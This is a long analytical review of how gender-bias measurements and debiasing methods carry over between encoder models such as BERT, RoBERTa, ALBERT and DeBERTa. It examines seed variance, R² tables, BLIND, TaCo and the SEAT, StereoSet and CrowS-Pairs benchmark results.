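RoBERTa and DeBERTa have different architectures, so comparing them calls for the unpaired design, with several copies of each. If each has only one public checkpoint, even the fixed-baseline design is impossible, because it needs several copies of at least one encoder. The Multi-Bootstrap would then draw the same seed every time and estimate the uncertainty from pretraining as zero. Researchers can still resample fine-tuning runs and test examples, but their conclusion would apply only to those two checkpoints rather than to RoBERTa and DeBERTa in general.

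The effect of debiasing on each encoder is measured with a paired comparison, since the ordinary and debiased models start from the same checkpoint. But each encoder has only one pair, so the results don't show how much the effect would vary if the encoder were pretrained again.

Seeds 0 and 1 of the MultiBERTs have the same design, but their bias correlations are 0.368 and 0.571. Each value is an average over 25 training runs, and the difference of 0.203 is significant at p = 0.009. The test correctly detects a difference between the two checkpoints, but the pretraining seed caused it. If the same results came from two encoders with different designs, they could be mistaken for good evidence that the second design causes more bias.

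Seed 1 stood out from the four others that Sellam and colleagues examined in the same detail, so this pair is not a random one. If the copies' scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.11, the difference between two random copies has a standard deviation of 0.11 × √2, or about 0.16, and roughly one pair in five differs by 0.2 or more. A difference between two encoders would have to exceed about 0.3 for fewer than one pair of copies in twenty to differ by that much.

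These thresholds apply to BERT-base on Winogender. None of the studies here compares several copies of RoBERTa or DeBERTa, so BERT's spread is only a proxy for theirs. Even testing many copies of both encoders wouldn't show how other designs behave, so a general claim also requires testing a wider range of models.

Jentzsch and Turan (2023), in *Gender Bias in BERT*, fine-tuned seven public checkpoints to classify the sentiment of film reviews. They measured bias by how much predicted sentiment differed between a version of each review with all gendered words made male and one with them made female. ALBERT's bias was about twice as large as BERT's and RoBERTa's. They attribute this difference to architecture, which they say has an "essential impact".

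The study used 63 classifiers, but the nine for each checkpoint all share one pretraining run. The best evidence for its conclusion is that ALBERT was the most biased of the three designs in both the base and large sizes. If chance alone determined the order, the same design would still come first in both sizes a third of the time. ALBERT may well be more biased, but showing this would take more separately pretrained copies.

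### Fluctuation during pretraining

Bias also depends on when pretraining stops. Tang and Jiang (2022), in *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models*, examined checkpoints that other researchers saved while retraining BERT and RoBERTa. For each of 923 professions, they hid the first word of sentences such as "She is a nurse" and divided the model's probability for "he" by its probability for "she".

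RoBERTa's loss levelled off after about 50,000 of its one million training steps. Tang and Jiang looked only at the second half of the run, but the ratios still fluctuated. Their standard deviation over time ranged from 21% of the average ratio for the steadiest profession to 95% for the least steady. The ratios were not noticeably steadier for rare professions, or for sentences where the model gave "he" and "she" a higher combined probability.

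They also compared five of the MultiBERTs, first averaging each copy's ratios over the later checkpoints to smooth out the fluctuations. The ratios for individual professions still correlated at only about 0.60 between copies, so two copies share about 36% of the variation between professions. A list of the professions that BERT stereotypes most could therefore look quite different for another copy.

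Ratios exaggerate some of these changes. If the probability of "she" falls from 0.05 to 0.04 and that of "he" stays the same, the ratio of "he" to "she" rises by 25%. Tang and Jiang also caution that such scores don't directly correspond to bias on a task like occupation prediction. They had only one RoBERTa run, so their results show that its bias fluctuates during pretraining, but not how much copies of RoBERTa differ.

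### Seeds in newer models

Recent work on seeds has mostly used generative models. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) expanded Pythia, a family of open models, to ten copies at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. They found that scores on gender-bias benchmarks varied a lot between copies, and they suspect that the cause is unreliable benchmarks, with too few or badly written test items, rather than real differences in bias.

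They also ran probes based on description length, which is used to calculate compression, and got similar results across copies for properties such as parts of speech and coreference. They didn't probe for gender, but the similar results are some reason to expect compression to vary less between copies than bias scores do. Anyone could test this on the MultiBERTs.

Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, tested the ten largest of these models on StereoSet and on CrowS-Pairs, which also compares stereotypical with anti-stereotypical sentences. They then tested 25 models with about a billion weights, each pretrained on a different mixture of data. The table shows how often the models preferred the stereotypical version in the gender categories, where 50% means no preference:

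| | Ten seeds: range | Ten seeds: standard deviation | 25 data mixtures: range | 25 data mixtures: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs | 56.88–61.25% | 1.31 | 55.00–66.56% | 2.76 |
| StereoSet | 62.75–67.45% | 1.36 | 64.31–69.80% | 1.65 |

On StereoSet, scores varied only a little more between data mixtures than between seeds. Each mixture has just one model, so seeds probably contribute to the variation between mixtures too. The comparison is rough because the two groups of models differ in size.

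Results for other types of bias varied more than those for gender. Scores for stereotypes about physical appearance spanned 19.44 points across the ten seeds. Judging from the percentages, this category has only 72 sentence pairs, while gender has 320. In both categories, the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring copies differ by 14 pairs, which supports the suspicion that small benchmarks cause much of the variation.

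Yahia and colleagues advise against choosing a seed to reduce bias, because the copy with the overall score closest to 50% was seed 3 on CrowS-Pairs but seed 4 on StereoSet. Van der Wal and colleagues had already identified these two as the only outliers among their 50 runs, with sudden jumps in training loss and unusual accuracy for their size. Both may look less biased only because their training went wrong.

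Fine-tuning seeds also affect results in newer models. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky fine-tuned models on the same instructions with three different seeds and measured the models' cognitive biases (systematic errors of judgement). Some biases were close to zero with one seed and much stronger with another, but averages over the three seeds correlated strongly with the biases of the fully fine-tuned model.

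## What happened when debiasing experiments were repeated on DeBERTa

Orgad and colleagues repeated their occupation experiment on DeBERTa and described the results as consistent with the RoBERTa trends. Their evidence is a single appendix table that lists only R² values, which show how closely each extrinsic metric follows compression or CEAT.

### The R² values for compression

Here are the values for compression on both encoders, before and after retraining the classification layer. "Correlation" is between the gaps and the share of women in each occupation.

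| Extrinsic metric | RoBERTa, before | RoBERTa, after | DeBERTa, before | DeBERTa, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPR gaps, correlation | 0.046 | 0.304 | 0.023 | 0.120 |
| TPR gaps, sum | 0.049 | 0.449 | 0.000 | 0.200 |
| False-positive gaps, correlation | 0.001 | 0.120 | 0.083 | 0.153 |
| False-positive gaps, sum | 0.353 | 0.046 | 0.055 | 0.013 |
| Precision gaps, correlation | 0.004 | 0.063 | 0.065 | 0.004 |
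| Precision gaps, sum | 0.150 | 0.291 | 0.083 | 0.118 |
| Independence | 0.251 | 0.382 | 0.034 | 0.084 |
| Separation | 0.066 | 0.165 | 0.000 | 0.117 |
| Sufficiency | 0.202 | 0.567 | 0.016 | 0.250 |
| Average | 0.125 | 0.265 | 0.040 | 0.118 |

Retraining strengthens the link on both encoders. R² rises for eight of the nine metrics on RoBERTa and for seven on DeBERTa. Each metric changes in the same direction on both encoders, except the precision correlation, where all four values are below 0.07. Orgad and colleagues take this as a sign of a general trend in how the metrics relate to the model's representations.

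The two encoders match on eight of nine metrics, but they had to match on at least six, because R² rises for eight metrics on RoBERTa and seven on DeBERTa. RoBERTa's only exception, the sum of false-positive gaps, is also one of DeBERTa's two, an overlap that would happen by chance two times out of nine. The table is therefore decent evidence that R² tends to rise after retraining, but weak evidence that each metric has its own characteristic behaviour.

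The order of the metrics is better evidence of a shared trend. After retraining, compression accounts best for sufficiency and the sum of TPR gaps on both encoders, and worst for the precision correlation and the sum of false-positive gaps. The rank correlation between the two "after" columns is 0.72, though this is weaker evidence than it would be if the nine metrics were unrelated, because they overlap a good deal. Before retraining, the two orders do not agree (the rank correlation is −0.18).

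Compression is more weakly linked to the fairness metrics on DeBERTa than on RoBERTa. After retraining, the average R² on DeBERTa is less than half of that on RoBERTa, and the values are lower for eight of the nine metrics. Compression accounts for 57% of the variation in sufficiency on RoBERTa but 25% on DeBERTa. For the sum of TPR gaps, the figures are 45% on RoBERTa and 20% on DeBERTa. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that the DeBERTa values are lower.

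DeBERTa's link looks weaker, but the drop could be due to chance. The appendix lists ten random seeds for all repeated experiments, which presumably include DeBERTa. With four training sets, that makes 40 fine-tuned models per encoder. With that many models, a standard test for comparing two correlations gives p ≈ 0.06 for sufficiency and p ≈ 0.16 for the sum of TPR gaps, so neither difference is significant. The test also ignores any variation from pretraining, since each encoder has only one checkpoint.

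A lower R² could also have more than one explanation. On RoBERTa, much of the link between compression and bias came from differences between the debiasing strategies. For example, oversampling doubled compression. If oversampling raised compression less on DeBERTa, R² would fall even if compression and bias were just as closely related. Noisier compression values would also lower R².

On RoBERTa, differences between strategies alone would produce an R² of about 0.27 for the sum of TPR gaps after retraining. DeBERTa's R² is lower, at 0.20, so the table gives no evidence that compression can be used to identify the more biased of two DeBERTa models trained on the same data.

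R² doesn't show the direction of a correlation, so the value of 0.153 for the false-positive correlation on DeBERTa could mean that models with higher compression are more biased or less biased. The paper plots individual runs for RoBERTa, which show the slope, but not for DeBERTa.

### Compression against CEAT

The other half of the table covers CEAT, the intrinsic measure that compares distances between word vectors. These are its R² values:

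| Extrinsic metric | RoBERTa, before | RoBERTa, after | DeBERTa, before | DeBERTa, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPR gaps, correlation | 0.042 | 0.049 | 0.051 | 0.006 |
| TPR gaps, sum | 0.022 | 0.036 | 0.036 | 0.098 |
| False-positive gaps, correlation | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.121 | 0.149 |
| False-positive gaps, sum | 0.079 | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.021 |
| Precision gaps, correlation | 0.006 | 0.002 | 0.150 | 0.025 |
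| Precision gaps, sum | 0.031 | 0.054 | 0.027 | 0.068 |
| Independence | 0.050 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.054 |
| Separation | 0.046 | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.009 |
| Sufficiency | 0.040 | 0.034 | 0.046 | 0.042 |
| Average | 0.036 | 0.021 | 0.050 | 0.052 |

On RoBERTa, compression has the higher R² in 16 of the 18 comparisons (nine metrics, before and after retraining). On DeBERTa, it does in only 10. Before retraining, it has the higher R² on only three of the nine metrics, and its average is slightly below CEAT's. After retraining, it has the higher R² on seven, although the values for one of those are close, at 0.153 and 0.149.

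Orgad and colleagues write that the rise in R² after retraining does not apply to CEAT. This fits RoBERTa, where CEAT's R² rose for three metrics. On DeBERTa it rose for six, though mostly by very little. They also write that CEAT's R² values are usually lower, which is true of DeBERTa only after retraining.

Nearly all of these values are small. With 40 models, an R² has to reach about 0.10 to be significant, and none of the nine compression values for DeBERTa before retraining does. CEAT's lead before retraining is therefore mostly a difference between two very weak predictors. Still, someone who had only the DeBERTa results and skipped the retraining test would have had no reason to prefer compression.

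### What is missing for DeBERTa

The paper gives no coreference results for DeBERTa, although coreference is the task on which compression and bias were most closely linked on RoBERTa. The comparison between encoders therefore covers only the task where the link was already weak on RoBERTa.

The paper also doesn't break down DeBERTa's occupation results by strategy. For RoBERTa, it reports the compression and extrinsic bias of the ordinary, oversampled, subsampled and scrubbed models, but for DeBERTa it reports only how well a line fits all of them together. It omits DeBERTa's accuracy, the compression of an untrained and a pretrained copy, and the experiment with a frozen encoder.

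Because of these omissions, two of the RoBERTa findings remain untested on DeBERTa. The first is that subsampling ranks ahead of scrubbing and oversampling, and the second is that scrubbing lowers compression while oversampling raises it. Testing either would require averages for each strategy, which Orgad and colleagues must have computed to fit the lines.

The DeBERTa results partly support the claim that compression predicts bias after retraining. Six of the nine metrics have an R² above 0.10 on DeBERTa, compared with seven on RoBERTa. If the slopes are positive, as they mostly appear to be on RoBERTa, lower compression goes with less bias on both encoders, but the relationship is weaker on DeBERTa. On DeBERTa, compression keeps its advantage over CEAT only after retraining.

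The DeBERTa table indirectly supports the most important RoBERTa finding, that subsampling is superficial. On RoBERTa, R² rose after retraining mostly because the subsampled models regained their bias. R² also rose on DeBERTa, as would be expected if subsampling were superficial there too. But other patterns could produce the same rise, such as a change in the oversampled models alone.

The paper reports "similar trends" on DeBERTa, which fairly describes the rise after retraining. That claim is much narrower than saying the debiasing results hold on DeBERTa, but a reader who sees only the one sentence in the main text could easily mistake it for the broader claim.

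### BLIND: the same methods on BERT and DeBERTa

*BLIND* (Orgad and Belinkov, 2022), a later study by two of the same researchers, gives the results for each method separately. It introduced a way to reduce bias without knowing anyone's gender or race. The researchers tested it alongside existing methods on BERT-base and the original DeBERTa-base, with five random seeds.

BLIND works during fine-tuning. A second, small classifier called the success detector reads the encoder's vector for each training example and predicts whether the main model will label that example correctly. The detector never sees the task's labels and doesn't know what the task is. If it can still tell that the main model will succeed or fail, Orgad and Belinkov reason, the example probably contains some simple shortcut, such as a clue to gender. BLIND then gives the example less weight:

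$$\text{loss} = -\,(1 - p_{\text{detector}})^{\gamma} \, \log p_{\text{main}}$$

Here *p*<sub>main</sub> is the probability that the main model gives to the correct label, and *p*<sub>detector</sub> is the probability that the detector gives to the actual outcome, success or failure. γ controls the strength of the down-weighting. With γ = 2, an example has a weight of 0.1² = 0.01 if the detector gives the actual outcome a probability of 90%, and 0.5² = 0.25 if it gives 50%. With γ = 0, every example has a weight of 1, so the method has no effect. Training on the detector's own errors updates only the detector, not the encoder.

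The study also tests a version that uses demographic labels. Its detector predicts gender or race instead of the main model's success, so the main model learns less from the texts that reveal gender or race most clearly. Both versions use the same form of loss, debiased focal loss (DFL).

The competing methods include scrubbing and two projection methods, INLP and RLACE, applied to the vectors of a fine-tuned model. FairBatch adjusts the make-up of the training batches. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains one model, then a second with extra copies of the examples the first got wrong. As a control, Orgad and Belinkov gave BLIND's detector random labels, which should have no effect on bias.

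### Sentiment: INLP breaks down on DeBERTa

The first task is to classify 100,000 tweets as happy or sad. It concerns race rather than gender, and uses African American English and mainstream US English as a rough proxy for the writer's race. The training data is deliberately skewed so that 70% of the happy tweets are in African American English and 70% of the sad tweets are in mainstream English. The TPR gap in this table is the root mean square of the gaps for the two labels.

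| Method | BERT: accuracy | BERT: TPR gap | DeBERTa: accuracy | DeBERTa: TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.779 | 0.267 | 0.775 | 0.270 |
| INLP | 0.756 | 0.196 | 0.633 | 0.086 |
| RLACE | 0.735 | 0.142 | 0.748 | 0.168 |
| FairBatch | 0.761 | 0.210 | 0.763 | 0.203 |
| JTT | 0.767 | 0.194 | 0.780 | 0.191 |
| DFL with race labels | 0.762 | 0.124 | 0.766 | 0.177 |
| BLIND | 0.761 | 0.240 | 0.782 | 0.243 |

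Taken at face value, INLP is a much stronger intervention on DeBERTa than on BERT. It lowers accuracy by about 14 points on DeBERTa and about 2 on BERT. It also gives DeBERTa the smallest gap of any method, while on BERT it ranks fourth.

The appendix suggests a different reading, because the accuracy of DeBERTa with INLP has a standard deviation of 0.161 across the five seeds, compared with 0.023 for BERT. The TPR gap averages 0.086 with a standard deviation of 0.118. Since the gap can't be negative, a standard deviation larger than the average means that results varied widely between runs.

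Those two numbers are exactly what would result if two runs had a gap of 0.215 and the other three had none. A model that gives every tweet the same label has no gap, because it treats both groups the same, and its accuracy on this balanced test is 50%. Three runs at 50% and two at DeBERTa's normal accuracy would average 61% with a standard deviation of 15 points, close to the reported 63% and 16. INLP probably reduced the sentiment classifier to chance accuracy in some runs and left it mostly intact in the others, though only the individual scores could confirm this.

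If so, INLP's first place on DeBERTa does not reflect successful debiasing. In the runs that did not fail, it would have reduced the gap from 0.270 to about 0.215, much as it reduced BERT's from 0.267 to 0.196. INLP's reliability is what did not carry over. Orgad and Belinkov mention the 14-point loss in the main text but report the spread between seeds only in the appendix.

Apart from INLP, the methods rank almost the same on both models. From smallest to largest TPR gap, the order on BERT is DFL, RLACE, JTT, FairBatch, BLIND, and on DeBERTa only DFL and RLACE change places. That swap means little, because the two methods differ by only 0.009 and RLACE's gap on DeBERTa has a standard deviation of 0.059. The reductions are less consistent in size. DFL lowers the gap by 0.143 on BERT and by 0.093 on DeBERTa, whereas BLIND lowers it by 0.027 on both.

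### Occupations: mostly the same order

The second task is occupation prediction on Bias in Bios. The undebiased models are nearly identical, which makes this a good comparison. An asterisk marks a significant difference from the undebiased model (p < 0.05).

| Method | BERT: accuracy | BERT: TPR correlation | BERT: sufficiency | DeBERTa: accuracy | DeBERTa: TPR correlation | DeBERTa: sufficiency |
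|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.864 | 0.809 | 1.559 | 0.864 | 0.819 | 1.597 |
| INLP | 0.853* | 0.782 | 1.216 | 0.852* | 0.730* | 1.050* |
| RLACE | 0.866 | 0.809 | 1.413 | 0.868* | 0.808 | 1.361* |
| Scrubbing | 0.863 | 0.704* | 0.901* | 0.858* | 0.729* | 0.788* |
| JTT | 0.846* | 0.761* | 1.417 | 0.841* | 0.770* | 1.398 |
| DFL with gender labels | 0.834* | 0.602* | 0.709* | 0.829* | 0.619* | 0.794* |
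| BLIND | 0.826* | 0.694* | 1.097* | 0.835* | 0.638* | 0.906* |
| Control | 0.864 | 0.796 | 1.602 | 0.865 | 0.795 | 1.403 |

The six methods rank almost the same on DeBERTa as on BERT for this task. By TPR correlation, DFL is first on both encoders, BLIND second, scrubbing third and RLACE last, and only INLP and JTT swap places. By sufficiency, the only change is that scrubbing overtakes DFL on DeBERTa by 0.006.

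INLP's accuracy loss no longer stands out, at 1.1 points on BERT and 1.2 on DeBERTa. INLP therefore doesn't always break down on DeBERTa as it did on the tweets. That breakdown may have happened because dialect is closely tied to the label in the skewed tweets, so removing information about dialect can also damage information about the label. But the same skew affects BERT, so it can't be the whole explanation.

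INLP lowers the TPR correlation by 0.027 on BERT, which is not significant, and by 0.089 on DeBERTa, which is. Showing that INLP works only on DeBERTa would require testing the difference between these effects, which is 0.062. If the DeBERTa runs vary as much as the BERT runs do, the standard error of that difference is about 0.05, so it could easily have arisen by chance.

The sufficiency results also make that conclusion doubtful. INLP lowered sufficiency on BERT from 1.559 to 1.216. The table doesn't mark this drop as significant, but that may be a mistake. The standard deviations over five seeds are only 0.15 and 0.07, so an ordinary t-test would find a clear effect.

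RLACE shows the opposite problem, a significant change that may mean little. It lowered sufficiency on DeBERTa by 0.236, but the control, which should have no effect, lowered it by 0.194. A real effect of RLACE would be hard to tell apart from whatever caused the drop in the control.

Orgad and Belinkov note that the papers introducing INLP and RLACE reported larger improvements, and attribute this to those papers' unbalanced test sets. The test sets in *BLIND* contain as many women as men in each occupation. So a method can appear to fail on a new encoder because the experimenter measured bias differently.

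The study's own methods reduce bias on both encoders, but not on every metric. DFL with gender labels lowers the TPR correlation by similar amounts, 0.207 on BERT and 0.200 on DeBERTa, and significantly lowers the root-mean-square TPR gap on both. BLIND leaves that gap almost unchanged on BERT (0.137 against 0.136), and its reduction on DeBERTa, from 0.134 to 0.123, is not significant. BLIND does improve the TPR correlation and sufficiency.

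The accuracy losses are similar, about 3 to 4 points, partly because of how the experiment was designed. For each encoder, Orgad and Belinkov chose the most aggressive settings that kept accuracy above 95% of that encoder's best value. This is a sensible way to make the comparison fair, but it means the experiment doesn't test what happens when BERT settings are copied to DeBERTa. For INLP and RLACE, by contrast, they used the hyperparameters from the original papers.

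In the earlier RoBERTa study, scrubbing roughly halved sufficiency. In *BLIND*, it lowers sufficiency by 42% on BERT and 51% on DeBERTa. The two studies calculate sufficiency with different distance measures, so the absolute values are not comparable, but a reduction of about half on all three encoders is some of the best evidence that a data-based method carries over from one encoder to another. *BLIND* doesn't test subsampling or oversampling, so their rankings in the RoBERTa study remain unchecked on other encoders.

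Orgad and Belinkov fine-tuned both encoders at the learning rate used in the RoBERTa study, and DeBERTa matched BERT's accuracy on the biographies. DeBERTa can therefore learn the task at this rate, even though it is slightly above the range that DeBERTa's developers tried. If the earlier DeBERTa experiment used the same rate, the model probably learned the task there too.

### Does BLIND work for the same reason on both?

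To find out why BLIND reduces bias, Orgad and Belinkov used compression to measure how easily gender and race could be extracted from the debiased models. As γ rose, both became harder to extract, although some values of γ gave noisy results. This happened even with the success detector, which had no access to either attribute. They ran these probes only on BERT.

For DeBERTa, the appendices describe the detector instead. It predicts the main model's success on occupations with 86% accuracy, compared with 85% on BERT. On tweets the figures are 81% and 76%. The detector also penalizes similar examples, meaning those for which it gives the right answer a probability above 0.5:

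| | BERT: correctly classified | BERT: misclassified | DeBERTa: correctly classified | DeBERTa: misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations | 95% | 33% | 94% | 36% |
| Sentiment | 94% | 22% | 95% | 13% |

On both encoders, BLIND mostly reduces the influence of examples that the model already gets right, which suggests that the first step of the mechanism carries over. The evidence for the second step, that giving these examples less weight makes gender harder to extract, comes only from BERT. DeBERTa's vectors could keep the gender information while its classification layer learns to ignore it. A probe and a retraining test on the debiased DeBERTa models would settle whether this happens.

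*BLIND* compares DeBERTa with BERT, not with RoBERTa. DeBERTa differs more from BERT than from RoBERTa, so similar results on the two models are stronger evidence that debiasing results carry over, but any differences are harder to explain.

### DeBERTaV3 beside RoBERTa

Jourdan, Béthune and colleagues (2023) tested a newer DeBERTa in *TaCo*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT), DeBERTaV3-base and T5-small on Bias in Bios, then compared four methods of removing gender from the vectors that the classification layer receives: INLP, RLACE, LEACE and their own, TaCo.

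TaCo first splits the CLS vectors into components (20 in the main RoBERTa experiment), then perturbs each one and measures how much the gender and occupation predictions change. It deletes the components that matter most for gender relative to occupation and trains a new occupation classifier on the rest.

On RoBERTa, deleting one component lowered a gender classifier's accuracy from 96% to 82.3%, while occupation accuracy fell only from 86.4% to 86.3%. Deleting four components lowered gender accuracy to 79.4%, about the same as fine-tuning on scrubbed biographies (79.8%). The lowest gender accuracy to expect is about 62%, which is the accuracy of guessing gender from occupation alone.

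Jourdan and colleagues report the same pattern for all four models, but they show the DeBERTaV3 results only as points in graphs, so readers can compare the shapes of the curves but can't calculate how much the effects differ in size. The study also measures how well a classifier can predict gender, not the gap in true positive rate (TPR) between women and men when a model predicts occupation, so it doesn't test whether a reduction in that gap carries over.

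The gender classifiers in the study include a logistic regression and a two-layer network. The network is the harder test for the older methods because INLP, RLACE and LEACE protect only against linear classifiers, as Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) point out in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*.

The two models in *TaCo* also trained for different lengths of time with early stopping, ten epochs (passes through the training data) for RoBERTa and three for DeBERTaV3. Fine-tuning on occupations can itself make gender harder to extract, as it did in the RoBERTa study, so this could contribute to any difference between the two curves.

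Jourdan and colleagues also looked at what the components represent, but only in RoBERTa and DistilBERT. In both models, the component most strongly connected to gender responded to words like "she" and "his". Its importance was 32% for gender and 5% for occupation in RoBERTa, and 37% and 7% in DistilBERT. Whether DeBERTaV3 also concentrates explicit gender words in one component is unknown.

### Adjusting the outputs instead

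Some debiasing methods change only the model's predictions, not the encoder or its vectors. Baldini, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Your fairness may vary*, tested two of these methods for toxic comment detection on 14 models, including the base and large versions of RoBERTa and DeBERTa. The study's gender category compares texts that mention gender with texts that don't, so it doesn't compare women with men.

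The first method flips some of a model's yes-or-no answers at random, with probabilities chosen to equalize the two groups' error rates. The second, Fair Score Transformer, adjusts the predicted probabilities and lets the user decide how much accuracy to give up for fairness. The measure of bias is equalized odds, here the larger of the gaps in true positive and false positive rates. On BERT, Fair Score Transformer lowered this measure from 0.10 to 0.05 for gender and from 0.18 to 0.08 for religion.

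Baldini and colleagues describe similar trends for the other models. This is less surprising than it would be for a method that alters representations, because researchers fit the adjustment to each model's own outputs, so it makes no difference how each encoder stores gender or whether two encoders store it the same way. For the same reason, a successful repetition on DeBERTa is not evidence about its representations, and the adjustment is lost when someone uses the encoder for another task.

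Their results also show that a single DeBERTa run can easily mislead. On the smaller of the two datasets, equalized odds for religion ranged from 0.11 to 0.30 for DeBERTa-large depending on the fine-tuning seed, while balanced accuracy stayed between 0.79 and 0.80. In the study's first experiment, the least and most biased of the 14 models on that dataset differed by about 0.15. Changing only the seed could therefore move DeBERTa-large from among the least biased of these models to among the most biased.

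More recent comparisons of several encoders often leave out DeBERTa. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar probed BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT and JINA, an encoder for document search. *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025) covers BERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT.

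## Debiasing methods compared on BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa

Most of the DeBERTa experiments dealt with gender information in a fine-tuned model. Other methods change the pretrained encoder before fine-tuning, and researchers usually judge them by intrinsic measures. Meade and colleagues provide the most useful comparison of these methods. They applied five to BERT-base, ALBERT-base, RoBERTa-base and the generative model GPT-2. Their main text gives the scores for BERT and GPT-2 and mostly describes the trends for ALBERT and RoBERTa as similar. The appendix gives the scores for all four models, and the three encoders differ more on gender than the main text suggests.

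Meade and colleagues compared five methods: counterfactual augmentation, dropout, INLP, SentenceDebias and Self-Debias. For the first two, they pretrained each encoder for another 2,000 steps on text from a tenth of English Wikipedia, swapping gendered words for counterfactual augmentation and raising the dropout rate for dropout. For INLP, they trained 80 gender classifiers one after another on each encoder.

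### Three benchmarks

The Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), a relative of CEAT, puts the words from WEAT into simple templates such as "this is a ...", then compares the vectors of the resulting sentences. The usual summary is the average absolute effect size across its six gender tests, where zero means no measured association.

In one StereoSet example, "our housekeeper is ...", the stereotypical completion is "Mexican", the anti-stereotypical one is "American", and the meaningless one is "computer". The stereotype score is the percentage of examples in which the model gives the stereotypical completion a higher probability than the anti-stereotypical one. The language-modelling score is the percentage in which it gives a meaningful completion a higher probability than the meaningless one.

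The two sentences in each CrowS-Pairs item differ in only a few words, and the score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotypical one. The ideal stereotype score on both benchmarks is 50, but a model that chooses at random also gets 50, and Meade and colleagues warn that this score doesn't show that a model is unbiased.

### SEAT: the same order, very different sizes

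This table shows the average SEAT effect for gender, with the change from the original encoder in brackets. Self-Debias is missing because it doesn't alter an encoder's vectors.

| Method | BERT | ALBERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.620 | 0.623 | 0.940 |
| INLP | 0.204 (−67%) | 0.345 (−44%) | 0.823 (−12%) |
| SentenceDebias | 0.434 (−30%) | 0.352 (−43%) | 0.846 (−10%) |
| Counterfactual augmentation | 0.722 (+16%) | 0.953 (+53%) | 0.880 (−6%) |
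| Dropout | 0.765 (+23%) | 0.697 (+12%) | 1.074 (+14%) |

The ranking of the methods is almost the same on all three encoders. INLP comes first and SentenceDebias second on each, and the only difference is that augmentation and dropout swap places on ALBERT.

The sizes of the reductions do not carry over between models. INLP cuts the average effect by two thirds on BERT but by only an eighth on RoBERTa. On BERT, four of the six tests showed a significant effect before INLP and none did afterwards. On ALBERT, the number fell from five to three. On RoBERTa, it stayed at five, and two of those effects were still larger than 1.2.

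Meade and colleagues suggest that INLP and SentenceDebias work well on BERT because they are designed to remove all gender information from the vectors. If INLP had removed all of it from RoBERTa's vectors, such large effects should not have remained. Perhaps 80 classifiers are enough for BERT but not for RoBERTa, or perhaps the directions INLP found in Wikipedia sentences are not the ones that matter in SEAT's short templates.

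A probe could distinguish these explanations. If it can still predict gender from RoBERTa's edited vectors for Wikipedia sentences, INLP stopped too early. If it can predict gender only from the vectors for the templates, the directions didn't transfer from one kind of text to the other.

Augmentation is the only method whose effect changes sign. It strengthens the association on BERT and ALBERT and slightly weakens it on RoBERTa. The reduction on RoBERTa is only 0.060, and the SEAT results don't include the spread over random seeds, so it could be due to chance. Dropout raises the average on all three encoders, although Webster and colleagues found that it reduced gender bias in BERT and ALBERT.

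### StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs: Self-Debias and ALBERT

On the other two benchmarks, even the ranking changes from one encoder to the next. These are the stereotype scores for gender, where closer to 50 is better:

| Method | StereoSet: BERT | StereoSet: ALBERT | StereoSet: RoBERTa | CrowS-Pairs: BERT | CrowS-Pairs: ALBERT | CrowS-Pairs: RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.28 | 59.93 | 66.32 | 57.25 | 48.09 | 60.15 |
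| INLP | 57.25 | 58.05 | 60.82 | 51.15 | 47.33 | 55.17 |
| SentenceDebias | 59.37 | 58.38 | 62.77 | 52.29 | 47.33 | 52.11 |
| Counterfactual augmentation | 59.61 | 55.85 | 64.43 | 56.11 | 49.24 | 56.32 |
| Dropout | 60.66 | 58.40 | 66.26 | 55.34 | 51.53 | 59.39 |
| Self-Debias | 59.34 | 61.52 | 65.04 | 52.29 | 45.04 | 57.09 |

On StereoSet, four of the five methods improve BERT, four improve ALBERT, and all five improve RoBERTa, though dropout does so by only 0.06 points. The totals are similar, but the method that fails is dropout on BERT and Self-Debias on ALBERT.

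Meade and colleagues call Self-Debias the strongest of the five methods. Their appendix shows that on CrowS-Pairs it moved ALBERT's gender score further from 50, yet they write that it consistently improved the scores of all four models for gender, race and religion. They are more careful about StereoSet, where they write that Self-Debias lowered the score in five of six cases on ALBERT and RoBERTa, but they don't add that the exception is gender on ALBERT.

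Self-Debias improved ALBERT's scores for race and religion on both benchmarks, so the problem seems specific to gender. Its cause is unknown.

For gender alone, INLP is arguably better than Self-Debias. Its scores are closer to 50 on both benchmarks for all three encoders and for GPT-2. Self-Debias is more reliable on race and religion, and it reduces language-modelling performance less. INLP lowers the language-modelling score by 3.5 points for BERT and 3.2 for ALBERT, while Self-Debias lowers each by less than 0.3.

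### When a model starts below 50

Before debiasing, ALBERT scores 48.09 on CrowS-Pairs, so it already prefers the anti-stereotypical sentence slightly more often. Self-Debias lowers the probability of words that a model associates with discrimination, and it reduced ALBERT's preference for stereotypical sentences by 3.05 points. A fall like this counts as a success on BERT but a failure on ALBERT, because it takes ALBERT's score further below 50.

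The appendix lists changes in the distance from 50, and these can also hide large movements in the score. Dropout moves ALBERT's score from 48.09 to 51.53, a change of 3.44 points towards the stereotypes. The distance from 50 shrinks from 1.91 to 1.53, so this appears in the table as an improvement of 0.38.

The scores are also too imprecise to support either reading. They imply that this version of CrowS-Pairs has 262 gender pairs, and that ALBERT rates the stereotypical sentence as more likely in 126 of them. Choosing at random on each pair would give a standard error of about 3.1 points. All six ALBERT scores, including the original model's, are within two standard errors of 50, so this benchmark detects no bias in ALBERT that a debiasing method could remove.

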